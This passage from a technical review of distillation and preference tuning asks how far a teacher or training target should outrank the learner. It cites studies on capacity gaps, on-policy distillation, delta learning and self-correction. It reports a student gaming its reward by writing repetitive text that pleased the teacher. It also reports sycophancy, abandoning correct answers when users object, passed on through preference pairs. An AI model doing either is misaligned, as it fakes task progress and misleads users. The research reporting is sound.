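For each question, the method ranks the correct answers by the student's score and picks one at random from the fifth with the lowest scores. The student trains on these answers, then scores all the candidates again because training has changed its scores. This process runs for three rounds. Hu and colleagues used 30 teachers and six students with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Across six tests, the three Qwen2.5 students averaged 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5 points higher than with the best rival method.

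The method selects correct answers that require little change in the student, but these need not come from a slightly better teacher. The answer that requires the least change can come from the strongest of the 30 models, and because it is correct, it may be far better than anything the student would have written. One part of the experiment kept teacher strength fixed. For open-ended instructions, all ten candidate answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, yet the 7-billion-parameter student scored 68.6 on an instruction-following test, compared with 62.7 for the best rival method. The gain for the two smaller students was under one point.

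It is harder to say whether the students improved, because the main comparison is with other ways of choosing answers and leaves out the students' scores before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students from the same family usually got worse at mathematics when they trained on another model's solutions. If that happened here too, answers that took little compute to generate may have worked best partly because they changed the students least.

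### When the teacher has to continue the student's text

Another weakness of fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is that the student only learns to continue from the teacher's steps, which are mostly correct. When the student works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, and one mistake can put it in a situation that no training example covered. On-policy distillation avoids this because the teacher responds to the student's text, but that text may be unfamiliar to the teacher and contain mistakes.

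In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The teacher also became less confident about the next token, though it stayed much more confident when continuing its own text.

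A less confident teacher gives weaker guidance. The student's reward for choosing a token is log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. If the teacher gives 90% to one token and 5% to another, the teacher's term, log p_T, differs by ln 18, or about 2.9, between them. If it gives them 30% and 25%, the difference is only about 0.2. The other term depends on the student's own probabilities, so an unsure teacher provides little correction and the student may drift further. Allowing longer solutions in training raised the student's score on the 2024 competition from 42.9% with a limit of 3,000 tokens to 45.8% with 9,000, but the score was only 43.3% with 39,000.

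Part of the effect may be that wrong reasoning is hard to correct partway through. A person who takes over a long and confused proof might also do worse than one who starts afresh. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of bad text, but in either case the teacher is worse at guiding the student than its performance on fresh problems suggests.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the student on text the teacher could follow. Where the student was uncertain, they gave extra reward to whichever of its likely next tokens would leave the teacher most confident one step later. Average scores rose by 1.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 2.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 3,000-token limit, the method did worse than ordinary on-policy distillation on all three years of the competition, but with 39,000 tokens it did 2.9 to 4.9 points better.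 When the researchers made the extra reward ten times larger, the student learned to write repetitive text, which made the teacher confident without solving the problem.

### Letting the teacher take over

Another solution is to let the teacher replace the part that went wrong. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) split the student's attempt into short segments and measured how much the student and teacher disagreed within each. It discarded the first segment where the disagreement passed a threshold, along with everything after it, and had the teacher write the rest. The student then received ordinary on-policy feedback on the part of its attempt that was kept and learned to copy the teacher's ending.

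This helped most early in training. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model reached 21.3% on mathematics tests after about 70 updates, while ordinary on-policy distillation took about 180, although both finished near 22%. In several runs, takeovers also became rarer as the models came to agree, so the student got less help over time without a preset schedule.

He and colleagues then used 23 comparisons from 13 experimental settings to study when takeover helps. They measured how far the student's score remained below its teacher's after ordinary on-policy distillation, as a share of the teacher's score. In 19 of the 23 comparisons, takeover helped if this gap was above about 10% and didn't help if it was smaller. The table gives some examples, and its last column shows the average difference in points between takeover and ordinary distillation over training.

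| Student and task | Teacher's score | Student's final score without takeover | Remaining gap | Effect of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B base model, mathematics | 35.5% | 22.3% | 37% | +4.4 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, mathematics | 58.5% | 54.2% | 7% | −0.6 |
| 1.7B model, coding, teacher writes 3% of tokens | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25% | +2.9 |
| 1.7B model, coding, teacher writes half of tokens | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25% | −7.5 |
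| 0.5B model, simulated household tasks | 86.9% | 3.7% | 96% | +0.2 |
| 3B model, simulated online shopping | 18.7% | 21.2% | −14% | −7.3 |

A large gap between teacher and student was not enough by itself to produce a better student. The smallest student had the most room to improve but rarely succeeded at the household tasks with either method, so it apparently couldn't learn what the teacher demonstrated. In the coding task, having the teacher write half the text left the student too little practice at continuing its own work. The teacher for the shopping task had trained on a different version of the simulated shop and was worse than the student in the new one, so copying it made the student worse.

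One of the four comparisons that did not fit the pattern was the coding run with too much takeover. In two others, takeover made almost no difference even though the student still had a large gap. In the fourth, a student on household tasks improved by 5.3 points on average despite a gap of only 8.5%, mainly because it learned faster. It finished only 0.4 points ahead.

The pattern is probably weaker than it looks from the count of 19 out of 23. Several comparisons share the same student and teacher, so they aren't independent. Both measurements also use the student's score under ordinary distillation, so if that run goes badly by chance, the remaining gap looks larger and takeover looks more helpful. Still, if teachers should be only slightly ahead, takeover should help most where the gap is small, and in these results it tended to help more where the gap was larger.

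### Which causes would remain for very large learners?

A strong teacher can fail to produce a better student because the student has too little capacity, because the teacher's style is unfamiliar, or because the training text doesn't match what the student writes. These causes often occur together, but they would change differently as students get larger.

Limited capacity should matter less as the student catches up with its teacher. In the formula from Busbridge and colleagues, a student with unlimited parameters and data matches any teacher, so a better teacher always produces a better student. But capacity is relative to the teacher, so even a very large student could have a teacher that is hard to imitate. In iterated amplification, for example, the supervisor's answers may take far more computation than one copy of the student can do by itself.

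Having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that a student will copy its teacher faithfully either. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) gave students the same architecture and starting parameters as their teachers, so each student could in principle have become an exact copy. The students matched their teachers only partly, and in some cases hardly more than networks trained without the teacher. Where distillation made them more alike, it increased agreement on the teacher's wrong answers more than on its right ones. This is partly expected, since two good models already agree on most questions they get right. But students with more capacity sometimes copied more errors, so a larger learner may be more exposed to its supervisor's mistakes. The experiments mostly used image and audio classifiers and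 very small language models, and nobody knows whether the same holds for frontier systems.

Unfamiliar style doesn't depend on size in the same way. Li and colleagues found that capacity gaps differed between base and instruction-trained models, and between general and mathematical ones, which suggests that a student's previous training affects what it can learn. A very large learner could still assign a low probability to a correct answer, though it might need fewer examples to adapt to a new style. Developers can also reduce the problem without weakening the teacher, by choosing or rewriting answers. If the supervisor consists of copies of the learner, its style should be familiar from the start.

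The mismatch with the student's own text is the most likely to remain. *DOPD* (2026) notes that researchers have also reported capacity gaps in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text. More capable learners make fewer mistakes per step, but developers give them longer tasks. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The supervisor then has to notice the mistake and recover from it, and a high score on fresh problems doesn't show that it can.

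## How much better than the learner's own answer should a training target be?

A much better answer usually differs from the learner's own in many ways, and only some of those differences make it better. This matters most in preference tuning, where the data record which answer was chosen and which was rejected, but not why. Suppose the rejected answer is the flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes. If the chosen answer is the same proof with one sentence corrected, training mainly favours the correction. If it is Furstenberg's topological proof, training could also favour topology, longer answers or that proof's formatting.

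The formula for DPO shows why. For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) − ln(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how closely the model must stay to π₀. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so everything before the first edit is the same for both answers and cancels out. Two answers written separately have little in common to cancel. Training then adjusts every token that differs, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

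### A small edit by a much stronger model

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether smaller differences between the chosen and rejected answers give a clearer training signal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered 32,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo revised each answer as little as possible to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging. In this method, called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In one case, Llama had written that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo changed this to three while keeping the outline of the answer.

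They built three other datasets from the same prompts. The first paired a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer with Llama's answer. The second paired two of Llama's answers, and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The third used other models' answers, taken from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes AI rankings.

The table shows the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, from a starting score of 41.45%. Word overlap is the share of the tokens in a pair that appear in both answers, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

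| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Word overlap | Edit distance | DPO | Best preference method | Fine-tuning on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's original | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
| Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| Better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
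| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 |

In the first and last rows, the same strong model supplies the chosen answers and the same learner supplies the rejected ones. Preference tuning worked well with the revisions but did harm with the fresh answers. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the fresh answers helped more than the revisions.

But the advantage of small edits depended on the training method. The gain of 7.65 points came from APO-zero, which trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. DPO only trains it to widen the difference between the two, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. With DPO, the revisions did worse than the judged pairs of Llama's own answers. The figures are also for the best of 18 saved versions of each model.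 On a later edition of the test, the best result for revisions was only 0.6 points above the best for those judged pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI model compares conversational answers, the judged pairs did better.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tried APO-down, a variant that lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one more. It worked best on the UltraFeedback pairs, where about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama. It made Llama worse when they used it on GPT-4-turbo's revisions. Suppose the chosen answers typically score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the learner's own 9. The preference is correct, but making the chosen answers more likely would make the learner worse.

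The edits in this experiment were small, but the editor scored 17 points higher than the learner on the same test. The results therefore support making small changes to the learner's answer, but they are not evidence that the supervisor should be only slightly ahead of the learner. A model might not revise its own answers as well as this editor did, since a model that miscounts restaurants may not notice the mistake on a second reading.

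### Targets no better than the learner

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve a learner, even if the chosen answer is no better than what the learner could already write.

The first test used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 per answer, and fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The pairs trained the model to use more headings but didn't teach it to stop at three. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the original average.

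The main experiment started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before its preference tuning. The usual preference dataset contains answers by models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o picks the best answer to each prompt. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models from the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, without checking which was better. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

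| Source of the chosen answers (its own score) | Source of the rejected answers (its own score) | Learner's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Usual Tülu 3 dataset | Usual Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 |

The best weak pair thus matched data made with far stronger models. The same pair raised an early version of OLMo 2 7B, another open model, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's usual data.

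The "weak" models were worse than the learner on average but better at some things. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1% and the learner 31.2%, so the learner's rise to 42.6% may be partly ordinary learning from better answers. Grade-school arithmetic is a cleaner case because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.2%, about ten points below the learner, but its pairs still raised the learner from 76.0% to 79.8%.

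In another controlled test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the target was no better than what it already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop after reversing the preference suggests that the gain came from which answers were preferred and not from preference tuning in general.

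Two studies found similar effects. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model. Pairs of answers from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model improved its mathematics about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although a program had checked only the DeepSeek pairs' answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B using three pairs of weak models. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 or 77.2, depending on the pair. All the models that wrote the answers scored below the learner.

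### How large should the gap be?

Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 ways, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The learner improved more as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew, up to about 0.55 points. Larger gaps brought no further benefit.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Once they came from a model about as good as the learner, better answers added little. But in supervised fine-tuning, only answers from models stronger than the learner helped, and the gains kept rising with answer quality. Even so, the best pairs with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. This may be partly because the learner had already been fine-tuned on answers by people and GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from more imitation.

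Two of the 21 datasets made the learner worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. During training, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the learner's own, because the learner then becomes less likely to write good answers. Weaker rejected answers would avoid this problem.

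The 0.55 figure may not hold generally, because it comes from one learner, one family of models and one AI judge. It is also an average, so it could mean that every chosen answer was slightly better, or that about half were a full point better and the rest no better.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same learner in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap between chosen and rejected answers. They collected several answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised the learner's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

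The two results are compatible if a gap only needs to be large enough to give a clear direction. The smallest gap in Pan and colleagues' comparison may already have been large enough, though the two studies used different scales. The gains also depend on the test, and on grade-school mathematics, improving the chosen answers added only 0.7 to 2.8 points. The reward model that rated the answers may also have given high scores to the same kinds of answers as the AI judge behind AlpacaEval 2.

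Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers depended on the subject. The rejected answers always came from the same 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen ones came from models with up to 49 billion parameters. As the model supplying the chosen answers got stronger, mathematics scores changed little but science and coding scores kept improving, even though all the training prompts were mathematical. The chosen answers improved as the gap widened, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

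They also had an AI judge rate the reasoning in each answer, for example on whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in a given rating did about as well as training on all 16,500. A large difference in quality is compatible with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' case for small edits, since changing one word can make an invalid proof valid.

What the reasoning model learned from these pairs is less clear. In another test, Lee and colleagues took both answers from the same 4-billion-parameter model and varied which were correct. The learner improved from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the final answer. Some of the gain may also have come from preference tuning itself, regardless of which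 answer was preferred.

### Why a contrast can lead past both answers

Pan and colleagues derive what DPO would produce with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it:

final probability of y ∝ π₀(y) × (P_c(y)/P_r(y))^(1/β)

P_c(y) and P_r(y) are how often the sources of the chosen and rejected answers write y. Suppose the learner's proofs are valid 60% of the time, the chosen source's 50% and the rejected source's 30%, and that "valid" and "invalid" are the only two answers. With β = 1, valid proofs get a weight of 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1, and invalid ones 0.4 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.29. The learner's success rate rises to 1/1.29, or about 78%, well above either source's. With β = 0.1, a more typical setting, the formula gives more than 99.9%. Real training stops long before that, but the tendency to overshoot is consistent with the model that turned nearly every word into a heading.

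This example assumes that the sources differ only in validity. Geng and colleagues prove a result that allows for other errors, but for a much simpler learner, logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it labels a point 1 or 0 depending on which side of a dividing plane the point is on. A model's alignment, α, is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. Its accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π, so alignments of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 correspond to accuracies of 80%, 67% and 60%.

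Suppose a learner with an alignment of 0.8 trains to prefer the labels of a teacher at 0.5 over those of a teacher at 0.3. Where the teachers agree, their labels cancel. Where they disagree, the better teacher is right only about 58% of the time if their errors are unrelated. But on average, the updates move the learner along the difference between the two teachers' directions, and this improves the learner at first if

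(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s

where α₀, α_c and α_r are the alignments of the learner, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The left side is the useful signal, here 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. On the right, s measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the learner's own errors. Since α₀ is 0.8, s has to be below 0.09.

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually tiny. If teachers' errors are random, the condition holds for about 88% of pairs in 100 dimensions and practically all pairs in 10,000.

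But the guaranteed improvement is small. Even with s = 0, the learner in this example can gain at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and training for a little more than twice the ideal amount wipes out the gain. Replacing the worse teacher with one that guesses at random raises the useful signal to 0.18 and the largest possible gain to about 0.6 points. This agrees with the finding that wider gaps help, but the theorem doesn't explain why Tülu gained six points.

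Unrelated errors don't explain why imitation does harm either. By the same algebra, imitating the better teacher alone would start with a useful signal of 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, which is larger than the contrast provides. Imitation does harm if it continues until the learner has fallen to the teacher's level, or if the teacher makes the same mistakes as the learner. If both teachers' errors overlap with the learner's by 0.3, imitation gives 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.06, so the learner gets worse from the start. The shared errors cancel in the contrast, so its signal is still 0.072. Real language models may be closer to this case, because they learn from similar text and so probably share many mistakes.

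### Differences that nobody meant to teach

Cancellation removes only what the two sources have in common. If the better model also writes longer answers or uses more bullet points, preference tuning can teach the learner these habits along with the quality, or instead of it.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily a single feature of style can give away which answer is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and p_r of the rejected ones, a classifier that looks at nothing else is right with probability

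½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, the classifier is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce the problem, but drawing answers from many models can, because the chosen answer then doesn't always come from the model that uses more bullet points.

Their experiments are the most serious challenge to delta learning so far. They took a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated the answers with Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The original data improved all six learners on average. With the new pairs, three learners got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less. For a seventh learner, OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while several datasets that each used a single pair of models lowered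 it by 0.14 points on average.

The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Length alone doesn't explain the poor results, because pairs from the OLMo 2 family also gave poor results despite having almost no difference in length. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and heading marks separated chosen from rejected answers fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain the learners with these features removed, so they haven't shown directly that style caused the poor results.

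They did test whether more variety helps. With answers from nine models and no judge, the average gain for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Two other learners also did better, but a fourth, Mistral 7B, did not. All the gains were well below those from the judged data. None of these tests repeats Geng and colleagues' main experiment, which used different learners and pairs. Their result for Tülu may well be right, but a developer can't assume that pairing any larger model with a smaller one from the same family will work.

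Sun and colleagues also found pairs that failed. Pairing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one, both from ZeroSearch, which trains search agents against a simulated search engine, lowered the learner's score on a test of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two models had trained against simulations of different difficulty and so differed in more than skill.

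Preference tuning can transfer a harmful trait through the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, even when no single training example shows the trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model that has answered correctly changes to a wrong answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference tuning. About half of the data for that stage were pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

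Only 4% of the data involved more than one exchange with a user, and the researchers found no example of a model giving in. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made little difference. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the learner's rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Pan and colleagues' formula uses the same kind of ratio. Rates of 4.5% and 0.2% have the same ratio as rates of 90% and 4%, 22.5 to 1, so a trait that is rare in both sources could still spread to the learner.

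Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest using sources that give in to users about equally often. The ideal pair would therefore differ greatly in the quality that developers want and hardly at all in anything else. This is hard to arrange because larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic.

### Imitation and contrast need different targets

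A learner trained by imitation needs answers better than its own. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made their learner worse, although the same answers helped as the chosen half of a pair. In Sun and colleagues' search tasks, fine-tuning on the chosen answers of one weak pair also made the learner worse. Even a strong source can stop being useful for imitation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning hurt the model's performance, while pairing that reasoning with worse answers gave a useful signal.

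When a learner trains on comparisons, how good the chosen answer must be depends on where the rejected answer comes from. In the earlier example, the learner's proofs were valid 60% of the time. Training raised this to 78%, using chosen proofs from a source whose proofs were valid 50% of the time and rejected proofs from a source at 30%. If the rejected proofs had come from the learner itself, the same formula with β = 1 would give exactly 50%, so training would have lowered the learner to the level of the weaker model that wrote the chosen proofs.

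Pan and colleagues confirmed that the two methods give nearly the same results in this situation. They kept a fixed set of good chosen answers and had the learner write new rejected answers throughout training. DPO then scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and the two methods differed by less than one point on the other benchmarks.

This explains why CLAIR needed a strong editor and delta learning did not. When the rejected answer is the learner's own, someone has to write a better one, even if only by correcting one sentence. If the rejected answer instead comes from a weaker model, a preferred answer at the learner's own level can be enough, provided the two sources differ mainly in quality.

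## Can a model produce its own slightly better targets?

The editor in the CLAIR experiments was a much stronger model than the learner. If no stronger model exists, the learner may have to do the editing itself. The supervisor and the learner then have the same parameters, so the supervisor can be ahead only if it works under better conditions.

A model could write several answers and pick the best, which helps if recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. People could also give it written principles to apply, or tools such as a program that runs its code. It could also receive privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available during training but not afterwards, such as a worked solution. Principles, tools and solutions add new information, while writing and checking more answers does not. The rules of Go also add information,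 which is partly why search produced such good targets for AlphaGo Zero.

A supervisor no stronger than the learner can also improve on flawed data. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, tracked a classifier's predictions for individual examples during training. When an example had a wrong label, the prediction first moved towards the correct answer, because the classifier was also learning from similar examples with correct labels, and only later settled on the wrong label. A second network of the same size can therefore learn more from the first network's predictions than from the original labels, especially if the first network stops training before it memorizes the wrong labels.

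### Asking a model to revise its answers

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early method of this kind. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it critique its answer for harmful or illegal content, and it pointed out the invasion of privacy. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. Further rounds, each using a randomly chosen principle, made the answers even less harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the final revisions.

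The only human oversight of harm came from about ten principles and a few examples. The model could already recognize a harmful answer, but its earlier training had rewarded only helpfulness. The revisions therefore changed the model's tendencies more than its abilities.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to ability, without training. The same model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, up to four times. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that required writing a sentence containing up to 30 given words. Checking such a sentence for missing words is much easier than fitting them all in. But on grade-school arithmetic, the three models tested gained between 0 and 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points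 when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that revision without outside feedback often made reasoning worse. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

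Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right, which makes almost any revision look useful. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% at first and 89.7% after up to two revisions with the answer key. Each question has five options, so replacing the wrong answers with up to two random guesses among the untried options would have raised the score to 87.9% (75.8 + 2 × 24.2/4). Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score fell to 38.1% after one revision.

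Huang and colleagues also questioned the gain on the 30-word task, because the feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved that information into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revising lowered this to 75.1%. On arithmetic, a majority vote over several answers was a better use of computation than debate between copies of the model. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83.0% with debate using nine answers, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine.

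Training has since fixed much of this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt and 41.4% after revising. Revising changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. Fine-tuning on successful corrections mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone, and practice on old mistakes did not help it correct the new ones it made after training. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with a bonus when the second answer was better than the first. Revising then raised accuracy by 4.4 points and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 1.4% of problems. The trained model revises without feedback, but its training required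 a program to compare its answers with the correct ones.

In newer models, checking is often part of writing the answer. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode in which they reason at length before answering, often reconsidering steps along the way. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version averages 63.1% on three mathematics competitions with thinking on and 19.3% with it off. Longer calculations probably account for some of the difference, but a model that made its answers worse whenever it reconsidered them would be unlikely to score so much higher. The 2023 results therefore no longer describe what models can do, though they still apply when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

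### Measuring the gap between generating and checking

A simple way to turn self-checking into training is to have the model write many answers, rate them, and train on those it rates highly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the potential gain the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

The gap is the supervisor's lead over the learner, where the supervisor is the same model plus its own ratings. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, of which 60 are right, and uses its ratings to keep 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 answers it keeps, 50 are right, or 71.4%, so the gap is 11.4 points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives about 29%. If the model keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

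Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. The smallest models, such as those with 0.5 billion parameters, had a zero or negative gap with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models explained their ratings, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to correct, and those that remain are harder to find.

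The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model in the Qwen2 family, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. Solutions to small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but this helps only a model that has learned how to check them. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing on these puzzles, while the 72-billion-parameter model had a gap of 17 points over its original accuracy of 8.8%.

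When the researchers used one model to check another's answers, the gap was larger when the checker was more capable and smaller when the model that wrote the answers was more capable. These results give no reason to prefer a checker that is only slightly ahead, except that a larger model costs more to run.

### Why the gains run out

The gap can also close. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell close to zero after two or three rounds, about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. Two of the models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because training taught them to put answers in the required format.

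The earlier example shows why repeated errors in checking matter. The model accepts five-sixths of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so one check multiplies the odds of a right answer by 5/3. If the errors were independent each time, accuracy would rise from 60% to 71%, 81% and 87% over three rounds. But if the model makes the same errors every time, the learner and its supervisor share the same blind spots. The model then accepts every type of answer left after the first round, so the second check removes nothing and accuracy stays at 71%.

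Different ways of checking may miss different errors. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a gap of 5.3 points when it judged its answers correct or incorrect and 2.8 points when it reasoned about a score from 1 to 10. When it kept only answers that passed both checks, the gap was 7.7 points.

Training on filtered answers also reduces the variety of a model's answers. Over successive rounds, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may reject answers that are correct but rare. Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem in 5% of attempts. It then has a 99% chance of finding that approach within 100 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, and later rounds have almost no examples of the approach to train on.

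### Guidance from a copy that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation brings in new information by giving a worked solution to one of two copies of the model. The other copy, the learner, writes an answer from the problem alone. The copy with the solution also receives the problem and the learner's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards that copy's. The learner's prompt never includes the solution, unlike when hints for hard problems put part of a solution there.

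Suppose the learner multiplies the known primes, adds one, and writes "the result is". It might continue with "prime", while a copy that has read Euclid's proof might prefer "not necessarily prime". *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which introduced the method under this name, relies on the intuition that a capable model can understand a solution it didn't find and use it to teach its weaker self. The supervisor needs few extra resources because it is the same model, and it gives feedback on every token the learner writes.

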